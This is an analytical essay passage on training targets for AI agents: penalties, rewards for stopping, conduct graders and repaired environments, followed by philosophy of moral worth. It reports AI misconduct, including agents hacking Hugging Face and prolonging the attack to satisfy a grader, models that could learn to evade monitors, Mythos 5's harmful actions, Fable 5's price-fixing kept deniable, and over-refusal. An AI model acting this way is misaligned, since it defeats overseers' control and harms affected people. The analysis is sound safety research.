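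The model's beliefs about its situation may have shaped which plan it adopted, and momentum may then have kept it on that plan. Anthropic compared its reminder about scope with no reminder, but an irrelevant interruption might also have made the model stop occasionally. Testing such interruptions would help measure the role of momentum. A result from the research model is suggestive, since it stopped in 14% of runs after a neutral sentence in its reasoning and in 5.5% without one. If irrelevant interruptions worked nearly as well as the reminder, the rule would have had little to do with why the model stopped. Much weaker results would mean that Mythos 5 was following the rule for at least one turn.

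## Training targets that separate effort from conduct

Reminders and questions act on an agent during a run, and developers can act earlier by changing what training rewards. They want an agent that tries hard and keeps to its limits, but an outcome reward depends only on the result. Developers and researchers have tried or proposed several other targets, and simple arithmetic shows where each helps and where it fails.

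### What breaking a rule is worth

In a training version of the closed salary folder example, the agent has no permitted way to get the file. Honest effort earns a reward of 0 because it cannot succeed, and stopping to report the obstacle also earns 0. Using a colleague's login works three times in ten and earns 1 when it works. The violation therefore earns 0.3 on average and everything else earns 0, so training strengthens the use of the login.

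The obvious correction is to penalize violations. Suppose a monitor catches half of them, and an agent that is caught loses the reward and a further 0.5. Escaping detection then adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the expected value of using the login, and being caught subtracts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is −0.10, so stopping is better.

But suppose one login opens ten files that the employee wants, so that success is worth 10. The violation is now worth 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, far more than stopping. In general, if a violation works with probability $p$ and earns $B$, and the monitor catches it with probability $c$ and deducts $F$, it is worth

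$$(1-c)\,pB - cF$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the agent scores higher by breaking the rule whenever $B$ is above about 1.67, because the benefit then outweighs the penalty. Similarly, a courier firm that budgets for parking tickets will block a fire exit whenever the delivery is worth more than the ticket. A side constraint would rule out breaking the rule however large $B$ was.

Other numbers in the formula can change too:

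| Change to the case with a prize of 1 | Value of the violation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| The prize rises to 10 | 1.25 |
| The agent gets better at finding working logins, and succeeds 90% of the time | 0.20 |
| The monitor catches 20% of violations instead of 50% | 0.14 |

The change in skill is the most awkward for developers, because the training is meant to make agents more skilled. A penalty that deterred an earlier model may not deter a more skilled successor.

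These averages also assume that the agent cannot tell which violations the monitor will catch. If it can, a violation that is certain to be caught is worth −0.5 and one that is certain to be missed is worth 0.3. Training with this penalty would then make detectable violations rarer and undetectable ones more common. Anthropic seems to have had this danger in mind when it added a monitor to its riskier training tasks in the summer of 2026. The company says it modified the monitor to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

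Anthropic had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs. It tries hard to avoid this because doing so could teach a model to hide its reasoning, so that a monitor reading it would catch less. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but no such monitor was running on those tests.

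### Paying an agent to stop

A developer could instead increase the reward for stopping. Suppose an agent always earns 0.2 when it stops and reports an obstacle. Without a penalty for violations, this wouldn't change its behaviour on the closed folder, because using the login is still worth 0.3. With the penalty, using the login is worth −0.10, so stopping is clearly better.

A flat reward of 0.2 for stopping makes the agent quit every task it would complete less than 20% of the time, including legitimate tasks it could have solved. If it has a 15% chance of finishing a difficult but legitimate task, trying is worth 0.15 and stopping is worth 0.2, so it stops. This also harms later training, because an agent that succeeds 15% of the time today might succeed 60% of the time after practice, but it never gets that practice if it has learned to stop at once.

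A better rule pays for stopping only when the task really is broken. Let $q$ be the probability, given what the agent has seen, that the task is broken. Let $s$ be its chance of success if the task isn't broken, and $r$ the payment for correctly stopping. Carrying on honestly is worth $(1-q)s$ and stopping is worth $qr$, so stopping is better when

$$q > \frac{s}{s+r}$$

With a 50% chance of success and a reward of 0.2, the threshold is 0.5/0.7, so an agent trained this way would keep looking for a permitted route until it was about 71% sure that there was none. That seems reasonable for an office errand, where an "access denied" message is sometimes a temporary fault. Raising the reward to 0.5 would lower the threshold to 50%. On a harder task, with a 10% chance of success, the original reward of 0.2 would make the agent stop once it was about 33% sure.

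The reward for stopping still needs to be paired with a penalty for the violation. When the agent is 60% sure that the folder is closed for good, honest effort is worth 0.20 and stopping is worth 0.12. If the login works as often as before and nobody penalises its use, the violation is worth 0.3, more than either.

The rule also requires someone to know which tasks are broken. Developers can ensure this by breaking a copy of a working task, much as Liu and colleagues built their pairs for testing abstention. Tasks that are broken by accident are harder to identify. For example, a grader could not have said with confidence whether an agent was right to give up on the ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved, even though a reward for stopping would have been most useful on those tasks.

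An agent can also earn the reward by breaking the task. If it has a 10% chance of finishing, it does better to damage the folder and report that it won't open. The grader therefore has to check who caused the fault. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by accident and then tried to end the task, which is behaviour a developer would want to reward. A grader given only the broken target and the report could not distinguish the accident from sabotage.

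An agent may not always need a reward for taking an exit. Anthropic's research model reliably took a penalty-free exit once its target had disappeared, although the change was to its instructions, not its reward. But if an exit earns 0 reward, training will favor any violation that earns more, no matter how clearly the prompt describes the exit.

### A limit on violations

Researchers who want something firmer than a penalty often use a constrained objective. If $R(\tau)$ is the score for a run and $N(\tau)$ is the number of violations in it, training looks for the policy that solves

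$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[N(\tau)] \le d$$

The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected violations at or below a limit $d$. A common way to solve this is to penalize violations, raising the penalty when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when violations fall well below the limit.

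A constrained objective works when the prize is 10, where a fixed penalty of 0.5 failed because the violation was worth 1.25. The penalty would keep rising, and once it passed 3 the violation would have negative value. The developer chooses how many violations are tolerable, and training finds the penalty needed to stay within that limit.

The limit still permits some violations. If $d$ is 0.01, an agent may break a rule ten times in a thousand runs, and it scores best by doing so where the violations add the most reward. These will tend to be the most valuable tasks, which may well be those where a violation does the most damage. The limit also applies to the average, so ten violations are acceptable if the other 990 runs are clean, whereas nobody would excuse a doctor for operating on ten patients without their consent because 990 others had given it.

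Setting $d$ to zero comes close to a side constraint in theory, but ordinary training rarely drives the chance of a violation to exactly zero, because a model that samples its next token gives every token at least a small probability. Training can also count only the violations that a monitor detects. If the monitor catches half of them, an agent with a measured rate of 1% has a true rate of 2%. Even with a perfect monitor, a thousand runs without a violation are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%.

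Anthropic now runs a monitor during its security tests that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags one, it stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the monitor blocks actions individually, it does not rely on averages, and it stops any attempt it recognises, however large the reward. But it does not change the agent's inclinations, and attempts it fails to recognise go ahead.

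### Graders that look at how the task was done

All of these targets need a way to judge conduct. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary.

For the office agent, such a grader would read the record of the whole run. It would check whether the agent used any login other than the employee's, whether it named the obstacle in its final message, and whether the obstacle was real. The grader might give a score of 1 for delivering the spreadsheet by a permitted route, 0.2 for accurately reporting that no permitted route existed, and −0.5 for using the colleague's login, even if the agent delivered the spreadsheet.

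It can be difficult for a grader to judge whether an agent had permission. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent wanted to run code on the company's systems but paused after writing that it should not do real harm to an outsider. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A grader that checked only for some kind of approval would have accepted that message, so it must also check whether the sender was entitled to approve the action. OpenAI says it is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is also developing long tasks in which an agent comes across exposed passwords or persuasive fellow agents and has to stay within its original permissions, a situation very similar to the office agent's.

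The same incident shows that agents may treat a check on conduct as one more obstacle. Most of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating. But some had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent found its answer through the intended weakness in the software. They concluded that the answer alone would not be enough, and in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores. These agents behaved worse because they expected someone to examine their methods, and they looked for a further violation that would satisfy the examiner. A conduct grader therefore has to be hard to satisfy through misconduct, and the safest design probably judges everything the agent did instead of one piece of evidence that the agent could obtain or fake.

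Anthropic had a milder problem with a reward meant to encourage honesty. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed that the model was adding too many disclaimers and caveats to its answers to earn that reward. The model had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even when the task description didn't mention one. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before it had learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks that had caused them.

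Honest people admit doubts, but such admissions are an unreliable sign of honesty because they are easy to produce. An office agent that reported the closed folder along with twenty other things that might be wrong would have said nothing false, but the employee would still have trouble finding the one fact that mattered.

One remedy is to score doubts for accuracy. Suppose the agent must state the probability $x$ that the task is broken, and loses $(1-x)^2$ if it is and $x^2$ if it isn't. If the true chance is $q$, the expected loss is

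$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2$$

which is lowest when $x = q$. Adding doubt that the evidence does not support now costs the agent something. This works only where the grader can find out whether the task was broken, and there is no equally simple formula for whether a report was clear or left out something important.

### Repairing the training tasks

Penalties and rewards are meant to outweigh the 0.3 that a violation earns on the closed folder. A developer can instead remove that 0.3 by repairing the task, either by opening a permitted route to the file so that honest effort succeeds or by deleting the stray passwords so that the violation fails.

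Anthropic regards flawed tasks as a disproportionate cause of misaligned behaviour, especially tasks that a model can pass by cheating, or only by cheating. By the spring of 2026 it was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for its main models for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. It reinstated these only after they had been repaired, and required someone to recertify each one before it could be used in another run.

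Some flawed environments still got through. In some cases, automated monitors had correctly raised an alarm, but human reviewers dismissed it as false. As with OpenAI's training, the scale makes it unlikely that every flaw will be fixed, and a model can still learn a good deal from a small share of a very large number of tasks.

Anthropic thinks this work is a major reason why its released models are less inclined to cheat in dangerous ways. The model it deliberately trained to cheat only partly supports this claim, because normal training would contain far fewer flawed tasks even without repairs. Measuring the repairs' effect would require comparing models trained on the same mixture of tasks before and after the freeze.

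Repair also has a less obvious drawback. If every training task has a legitimate solution, an agent learns that every obstacle has a way round it. In a real office, there may be no permitted way to open a folder. Developers who remove accidental dead ends therefore also need to add some tasks that deliberately have no legitimate solution, and reward the agent for stopping. Repair and OpenAI's graders complement each other here, because repair keeps the agent from learning that violations are rewarded, while the graders teach it that stopping can be the right result.

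Anthropic also adds alignment environments, which are training tasks designed to teach good conduct, and reports evidence that these can substantially reduce reward hacking. Training in good conduct on some tasks seems to reduce cheating on others, which suggests that a developer does not have to find every flaw a model could exploit.

Developers can also improve how they word limits. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies when a description would be false, as it was in Anthropic's own incidents.

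### Rewards for moral reasoning

The rewards so far have concerned rules and permissions, but some researchers reward moral considerations directly. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) describes earlier work in which Tennant and colleagues trained language models on games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Each moral outlook had its own reward function. A utilitarian reward might be the total that both players earn, while a reward based on duties might deduct points for betraying a partner who has just cooperated.

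A reward based on consequences would penalize the office agent for each employee whose salary it exposed, but not if the folder turned out to be empty. A reward based on duties would penalize it by the same amount for using someone else's login, whatever the folder contained.

An and Du wanted models to apply a moral outlook to situations that were not in their training data. They took 680 scenarios in which human judges had disagreed about which of two actions was better. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason about each scenario and choose an action as a utilitarian, then as a deontologist concerned with obligations, and then as a virtue ethicist concerned with character, which gave 2,040 choices with reasoning. They then trained Qwen3-4B, the small model Zhu and colleagues had also used, with a reward for both the choice and the reasoning that led to it.

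On scenarios the model had not seen, its alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology. An and Du's scoring method exaggerates small differences. They measure how often the model's choices match each outlook, then convert those rates into scores with a softmax, which magnifies differences more at lower temperatures. With three outlooks and a temperature of 1, no score could move by more than about 0.42, so the temperature must have been lower. At 0.1, for example, a model that agreed with the utilitarian verdict 80% of the time and with each of the others 60% of the time would score 0.79 for utilitarianism. Training clearly moved the model towards the chosen outlook, but the 0.757 rise does not mean that it changed three quarters of its answers.

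Rewarding a model for its reasoning as well as its choices makes it less likely to learn a shortcut. In the test scenarios, the option numbered first in the data matches the deontological verdict 74.7% of the time, so a model rewarded only for its choices might learn to favour whatever features that option usually has, without considering obligations at all. However, a reward for reasoning could also teach a model to give deontological arguments while choosing on other grounds.

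The larger limitation is that the model only chose between two described actions, with no task to finish and no competing reward. In the closed-folder example, a moral reward would have to compete with the 0.3 from the login. If developers added the moral reward to the reward for finishing, a large enough task reward could still outweigh it, even if the reasoning it encouraged was about absolute duties. *MoralReason* makes it more plausible that models can learn a general way of deciding moral questions instead of a list of answers. Testing whether they would still apply it when another reward favors the wrong action would take an experiment with tools and a tempting shortcut.

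### Written rules and Microsoft's draft

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and use the text to guide its training. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. The draft puts human control above performance and autonomy, as Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft publie un Code de conduite pour encadrer ses IA* points out. THE Journal reported the same month that the draft requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

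That rule ranks actions first by whether they respect the rules, and then ranks only those that do by how much they achieve. In the closed folder case, it ranks stopping above using the login whether the reward is 1, 10 or a million, as a side constraint requires.

Other parts of the draft cover cases that a grader might miss. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models must work within the bounds operators set and may not expand their goals on their own. Any agents they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. Without this rule on delegation, an office agent could keep the violation out of its own record by asking a second agent to fetch the file. The draft also ranks whose instructions take priority, and web pages and other outside content cannot change the core rules. A ranking like this would have helped OpenAI's model when the NanoGPT contest's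 instructions conflicted with the company's.

However, someone has to turn the rules in a document into scores or examples before they can serve as a training target, and the earlier arithmetic then applies. If a monitor misses half of the violations, an undetected violation that succeeds still scores 1, regardless of the document's priorities. People who build graders can use the code to decide what to look for, but it cannot make the graders accurate. There is also no evidence yet about the code's effects. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it. The company planned to revise the text towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide its models from 2027.

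### Caution and clever shortcuts

An agent that gives up on tasks too readily is also a problem. Liu and colleagues gave no credit to agents that always refused, and a training target needs to do the same. How well the target works depends heavily on how often the conduct grader is wrong.

Suppose the employee needs only the department's total salary bill, which the agent finds is in a published budget. The agent is permitted to look there, and doing so has a 60% chance of producing what the employee needs. But the grader is set up for agents that go through the folder, and it mistakes unusual methods for violations half the time. Using the budget then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If stopping earns 0.2, training will teach the agent to give up even when it has found a permitted method that would probably work.

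OpenAI therefore faces a real difficulty in deciding which shortcuts to penalise, but it helps to ask separately whether a shortcut is permitted and whether it serves the purpose of the task. The budget meets both conditions. The colleague's login would serve the employee's purpose but isn't permitted. OpenAI recalls an old example of a shortcut that was permitted but didn't serve the task's purpose. An agent in a boat-racing game got a high score without breaking any rule of the game, because it had learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

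Neither answer depends on how clever or unexpected the method is. A grader that penalises unexpected methods will discourage good ideas along with bad ones. In unclear cases the agent can ask, which is presumably why OpenAI's graders reward requests for clarification. If it asks too often, though, an employee who has to approve every step may save no effort by having the agent fetch the file.

### The same act under another description

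Whether a shortcut is permitted may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a model trained on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in wider ways that the training had not rewarded, such as trying to sabotage research code.

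The researchers then told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. It kept hacking, but the wider misalignment fell by roughly 75–90%.

The acts and the rewards were much the same in both cases, so the cheating alone cannot explain the wider effect. The behavior that spread to other situations depended largely on what the cheating counted as. Similarly, a girl who learns to bluff at poker can do it every week without becoming a liar, because deceiving the other players is part of the game. If she learned that lying to her parents got her what she wanted, the habit would probably spread.

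Permission also changes what a model practises when it takes a shortcut. If the prompt forbids the shortcut, the model practises overriding what people want, whereas if the prompt allows it, the model practises finding shortcuts. An outcome reward is the same in both cases, but the model evidently learned different things from them. Developers therefore have to judge a training task by both the actions it rewards and how the prompt describes them.

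A model could produce this result without understanding right and wrong. In the human writing that language models first learn from, people who cheat often do other bad things too, while people who use an allowed trick usually don't. Training may simply have drawn on that association. The result could come from a grasp of moral meaning or from a learned pattern that closely matches it.

The new description is limited as a training method because it does not stop the hacking. If the prompt told the office agent that borrowed logins were fine, using one would still earn 0.3 and the agent would still learn to do it. When the agent later encountered a real folder with a real access rule, it would have to notice that the permission no longer applied. The method is best seen as protection against flaws that repair has missed, so that a model that learns to cheat on some tasks does not become dangerous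 on others.

The protection may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. If that happened here, a model might pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when something in its prompt resembled its training. Researchers could test for this with prompts that closely resemble the training prompts but forbid the hacking.

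## Whether restraint produced by training is moral conduct

Suppose the training works, and whenever an office agent is denied access to a salary folder, it reports the obstacle and doesn't use a colleague's login. A careful human assistant would do the same. Whether the agent's restraint is moral conduct or only behaviour that matches it depends on why the agent stops, and perhaps also on how it acquired that reason.

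### Doing right for the right reason

In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would never notice being cheated, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant said that such an act accords with duty but is not done from duty, and that only acts done from duty have moral worth. He thought people who help others because they enjoy it deserve praise and encouragement, but that their help has no moral worth either.

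A grader that evaluates only the act cannot tell whether it was done out of duty or for another purpose. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which turns Kant's test of universal law into formal logic for use in machines, therefore evaluates an act together with its purpose. It treats tackling pollution out of duty differently from tackling it for public relations.

An agent is in the shopkeeper's position only if it stops in order to be rewarded. Training made the office agent more likely to stop by rewarding it for stopping, but the agent's own reason for stopping may be something other than reward. Similarly, a woman whose parents praised her for honesty may be honest as a result of that praise and still never think of praise when she hands in a lost purse. The model that Anthropic trained in hackable environments often wrote that it wanted to satisfy the grader, and if it had stopped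 for that reason, its restraint would have had no moral worth.

An agent that had simply acquired an aversion to other people's logins would be more like Kant's cheerful helper. Many philosophers now think Kant judged such people too harshly. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong because it robs Jim's owner. Huck is not acting from duty as he understands it, but Arpaly gives him credit because he has come to see Jim as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes helping him right. On this view, an act has moral worth when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits defended a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010).

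Stopping at the closed folder is right because forty employees have a claim to privacy and because the company is entitled to decide who sees the file. The agent's restraint meets Arpaly's condition if either of these reasons moves it, but not if the words "access denied" merely set off a habit. The agent need not be able to explain itself, since Huck's explanation of what he was doing was wrong, and a good explanation doesn't prove that the agent acted on it.

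Markovits argues that an act can have moral worth even if its motive would have failed under greater temptation. Kant's complaint about the shopkeeper might suggest otherwise. It was partly that the shopkeeper's motive leads him to the right act only by luck, because he would cheat if cheating were profitable. But Markovits describes a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers, though he would not have done so if his dog had needed him at the time. The rescue was still admirable. By the same reasoning, an agent that stops today for the employees' sake acts well, even if a larger reward would have led it to use the login. A developer also needs the agent to stop when the reward is larger, and the moral worth of a single act doesn't guarantee that.

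### Becoming good by practice

The agent's restraint may still count as moral conduct even though it came from training. Aristotle held in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, and that lawgivers make citizens good by forming their habits. For example, a small child shares her toys at first because an adult is watching and later, if all goes well, because the other child would like a turn.

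Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, but he saw a puzzle in this, since someone who does just acts would seem to be just already. He answered by comparing virtue with grammar. A pupil can write a correct sentence by chance, or because the teacher dictated it, without knowing grammar. Similarly, someone can do a just act without being just. To act as a just person does, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a stable character.

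The parallel with AI holds as far as origins are concerned. Virtuous people were also shaped by early reward and correction, so such training does not by itself rule out virtue. In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) imagines machines developing much as children do. They first follow rules because others demand it and may punish them, and later accept the rules as reasons in themselves.

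The comparison with a child's moral training holds less well for what happens during the practice. A child who snatches a toy sees the other child cry, and may feel ashamed. Aristotle treated such feelings as signs of character, and thought that people who abstain are temperate only if they are glad to. Nobody knows whether an AI agent has feelings of this kind. A reward of 0.2 for stopping is also the same whether the folder held forty salaries or a lunch menu. Language models are trained on many explanations of why privacy matters, but the reward does not depend on whether they used those reasons.

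A child takes part in her own upbringing. She can ask why she has to share, reject a poor answer, and eventually correct her parents, whereas training changes a model between runs without its agreement. Training also usually ends when the scores are good enough, which can happen before the model has learned to stop for the right reason. Parents can be fooled by good behavior too, but they live with the child for years and see her in situations that nobody arranged.

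In a discussion on the Cosmos Institute blog, a reader compared a trained model to an eager newcomer who learns a community's standards by being very sensitive to approval. The reader thought such behavior could not be virtue, almost by definition. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* prompted the comment, was unsure whether it could amount to moral competence. Human newcomers sometimes come to care about the standards themselves, and it is hard to tell from the outside when this has happened.

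### Values that someone else chose

Developers choose an agent's values for their own purposes, whereas parents do not usually design a child to do a particular job. Two arguments about manipulated people suggest that this difference might remove the agent's responsibility altogether.

Derk Pereboom presented the first in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). A man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He endorses the desire he acts on, and he would have acted differently if he had had sufficiently strong reasons to. Pereboom describes four ways in which this could have come about:

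1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning directly as he deliberates, and make it selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community drilled selfish reasoning into him when he was too young to resist.
4. Nobody interfered, but earlier causes determined his reasoning, as they determine everything else.

Most people think Plum is not to blame in the first case. Pereboom argues that no step from one case to the next changes anything relevant, so Plum is not to blame in the fourth case either. If he is right, nobody deserves blame in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

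The office agent falls between the second case and the third. Its developers shaped how it reasons before it started work, but nobody steers it during a run. If Pereboom is right, the agent deserves neither blame for using the login nor praise for leaving it alone. But in a deterministic world the same would be true of the employee who asked for the spreadsheet, so the argument is not specific to machines.

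Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), involves no interference with anyone's brain. A goddess called Diana puts together a fertilised egg, having worked out that in her deterministic universe it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a certain thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up healthy and thoughtful, and does it after careful deliberation. The argument runs:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
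2. Ernie does not differ in any relevant way from anyone else born into a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Mele presents this as a problem to solve and does not endorse the conclusion. Ernie resembles an AI agent in that his designer's purposes were present from the beginning and did not override an earlier self. But Diana foresaw and intended the act that Ernie performed. OpenAI did not foresee that its model would post contest results in public, and had told it not to. In this respect, a developer's influence is closer to a parent's than to Diana's.

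Compatibilists have two main replies. Michael McKenna argued in 2008 that if Plum has every ability that ordinary responsible people have, he is responsible even in the first case. McKenna reasons from the fourth case back to the first because we are surer that ordinary people can deserve blame than we are about people whose brains are controlled remotely. The other reply is that the cases differ in a relevant way. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a person's way of deliberating be his own could excuse Plum when neuroscientists take over his reasoning, but would not excuse people with a normal upbringing.

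Neither reply rules out a designed agent. On McKenna's, responsibility depends entirely on the agent's abilities. Fischer and Ravizza's also requires ownership, which nobody has shown that an AI agent meets. Podschwadek also thinks that praise and blame are compatible with determinism, because they assume that a being can accept moral rules for good reasons, which it can do even if its acceptance was determined.

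Both manipulation arguments are about what someone deserves. If Diana had designed Ernie to be kind and he comforted a crying child, he would still be doing it for the child's sake. So even someone who refuses to praise a designed agent can ask whether it stops for the right reason.

### A machine that could refuse

Podschwadek draws a consequence that developers may not like:

1. A praiseworthy agent follows moral rules because it accepts them as reasons in their own right, and not from fear of punishment or because someone hard-wired them.
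2. An agent that can accept a rule on reflection can also reject it on reflection.
3. So a praiseworthy machine must be able to act against the moral rules it was given.

Podschwadek imagines a service robot at a military base. A drunk colleague, Frank, refuses to move out of a doorway, and the robot could use its taser to clear the way. It believes that this would work but would be wrong. To deserve praise for holding back, it must also believe that this moral judgement is justified and should guide its actions. If it spared Frank only to avoid being dismantled, it would do the right thing but deserve no praise.

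A clever machine might examine its moral rules and notice that they are incomplete and sometimes conflict. It might fill the gaps sensibly, but the risk is that it would stop treating the rules as binding. Podschwadek expects that if many machines did so, governments would demand safeguards that prevent machines from reflecting on their moral rules. Such safeguards might not be technically possible. If they were, a machine that had them would be good only as a tool, not as a moral agent.

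Being unable to act otherwise does not necessarily rule out moral credit. Some parents could not bring themselves to hurt their children for any reward, and we do not admire them less for it. Susan Wolf has argued that a person who cannot help doing right still deserves praise if this is because she sees so clearly what is right. The inability removes credit when its cause has nothing to do with her grasp of the reasons, as with hard-wiring.

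A developer might therefore hope for an agent that can reconsider its rules but never finds good reason to break them. However, agents can reconsider badly, as Mythos 5 did when it persuaded itself that the software maintainer was simulated. Microsoft's draft code requires models to fail a task rather than work around a rule, which makes them closer to a knife, which can't reconsider anything. This is a sensible choice for a company with salary records to protect, because its employees need their pay kept private more than they need a praiseworthy agent.

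### Conformity and commitment

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) distinguishes conforming to a norm from adhering to it. Adherence requires a commitment, and Fleig-Goldstein follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami in holding that a committed person must be ready to criticise herself when she falls short and to try to do better. A driver committed to the speed limit may therefore break it once and be to blame, whereas a car with a speed limiter deserves no credit for never breaking it.

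Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test that avoids having to find beliefs inside a model, which present methods do poorly. The test is whether the system keeps pursuing the norm as well as it can when its own limits change. OpenAI's models, for instance, remembered instructions less well as their runs grew longer. An agent committed to the access rule might respond by copying the rule into its notes or rereading it before opening each file, whereas an agent that merely conformed would do nothing to avoid forgetting it. This is a good test of what a system is organised to achieve. It seems less able to show that the system thinks it ought to achieve it, since an addict who runs short of money can also be resourceful in getting the drug without thinking that he should have it.

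Another approach is to vary the situation until different motives lead to different acts. The office agent might be after the reward, it might obey access rules as such, or it might care about the employees' privacy:

| Situation | Wants the reward | Obeys access rules | Cares about privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, private salaries, known grader | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Rule, private salaries, no grader | Uses the login | Stops | Stops |
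| No rule, private salaries, no grader | Uses the login | Uses the login | Stops |
| Rule, public price list, no grader | Uses the login | Stops | May use the login |

Most training tasks resemble the first row, where all three agents earn the same score. Motive still matters, even to people who have no interest in moral worth, because it determines what the agent will do in situations that its training did not cover.

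*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) argues that common training methods produce only shallow alignment. They strengthen particular responses to particular kinds of request, so a model refuses requests like those it was trained to refuse but has no general ability to decide between conflicting norms. Millière showed that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 could be led to produce harmful material when a request put enough weight on being helpful, even after it had noted the danger in its reasoning. Con artists use similar pressure on employees, for example by posing as a colleague who urgently needs a file, but an employee with time to think can ask whether there is a safer way to help.

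According to Millière, real deliberation about norms has at least four parts: noticing a conflict between norms even in an unfamiliar setting, judging how much each norm matters there, settling the conflict on principle, and acting on the result. R1 dates from early 2025, and developers have since changed their methods. Millière considers one of these methods, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, promising. It trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Anthropic also reports that adding alignment environments to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, so the improvement extended beyond the cases used in training.

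It is hard to say how far this restraint extends. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, which had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted in similar ways about 30% of the time. The newer models hardly ever attempted an attack in Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios. Firm restraint for a moral reason should vary less between sets of tests. However, before the newer models acted in Anthropic's version, they always wrote, correctly, that it was simulated.

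Lazar's research group tested the opposite situation, in which users asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and helping would hurt nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate as when refusal was justified. Grok rarely refused in either situation, and Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. A model that refuses regardless of the rule is responding to the rule's existence rather than to what makes a rule worth following. Lazar blames training for this rather than a lack of ability, since the best models can match philosophers at writing criteria for judging moral reasoning.

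### Price-fixing as market stabilisation

An agent's stated principles are evidence of commitment only if it acts on them. In June 2026 Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run simulated businesses, had Claude Fable 5 run a vending machine against machines run by other agents. The prompt stated that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model first ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run it considered proposing an agreement to a competitor, and noted that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

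In the five runs of this contest, Fable 5 was the only model that initiated collusion. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With samples this small, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the record of Fable 5's reasoning.

Acting against a professed principle is not always a fault, since Huck Finn acted better than his. Fable 5 acted worse than its principle, and the reason it gave, that the scheme could be denied, was self-interested, like the shopkeeper's. By its own principle, it could not excuse itself on the grounds that a simulation has no real customers, because it had already written that price-fixing was wrong even in a simulation. That would otherwise have been its best excuse, just as a player who bankrupts her friends at Monopoly has done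 nothing cruel.

The model would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs pressed it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it does. Alternatively, training may have covered insurance fraud more thoroughly, or the model may have judged it worse than price-fixing. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the fraud easy to hide and the price-fixing easy to discover.

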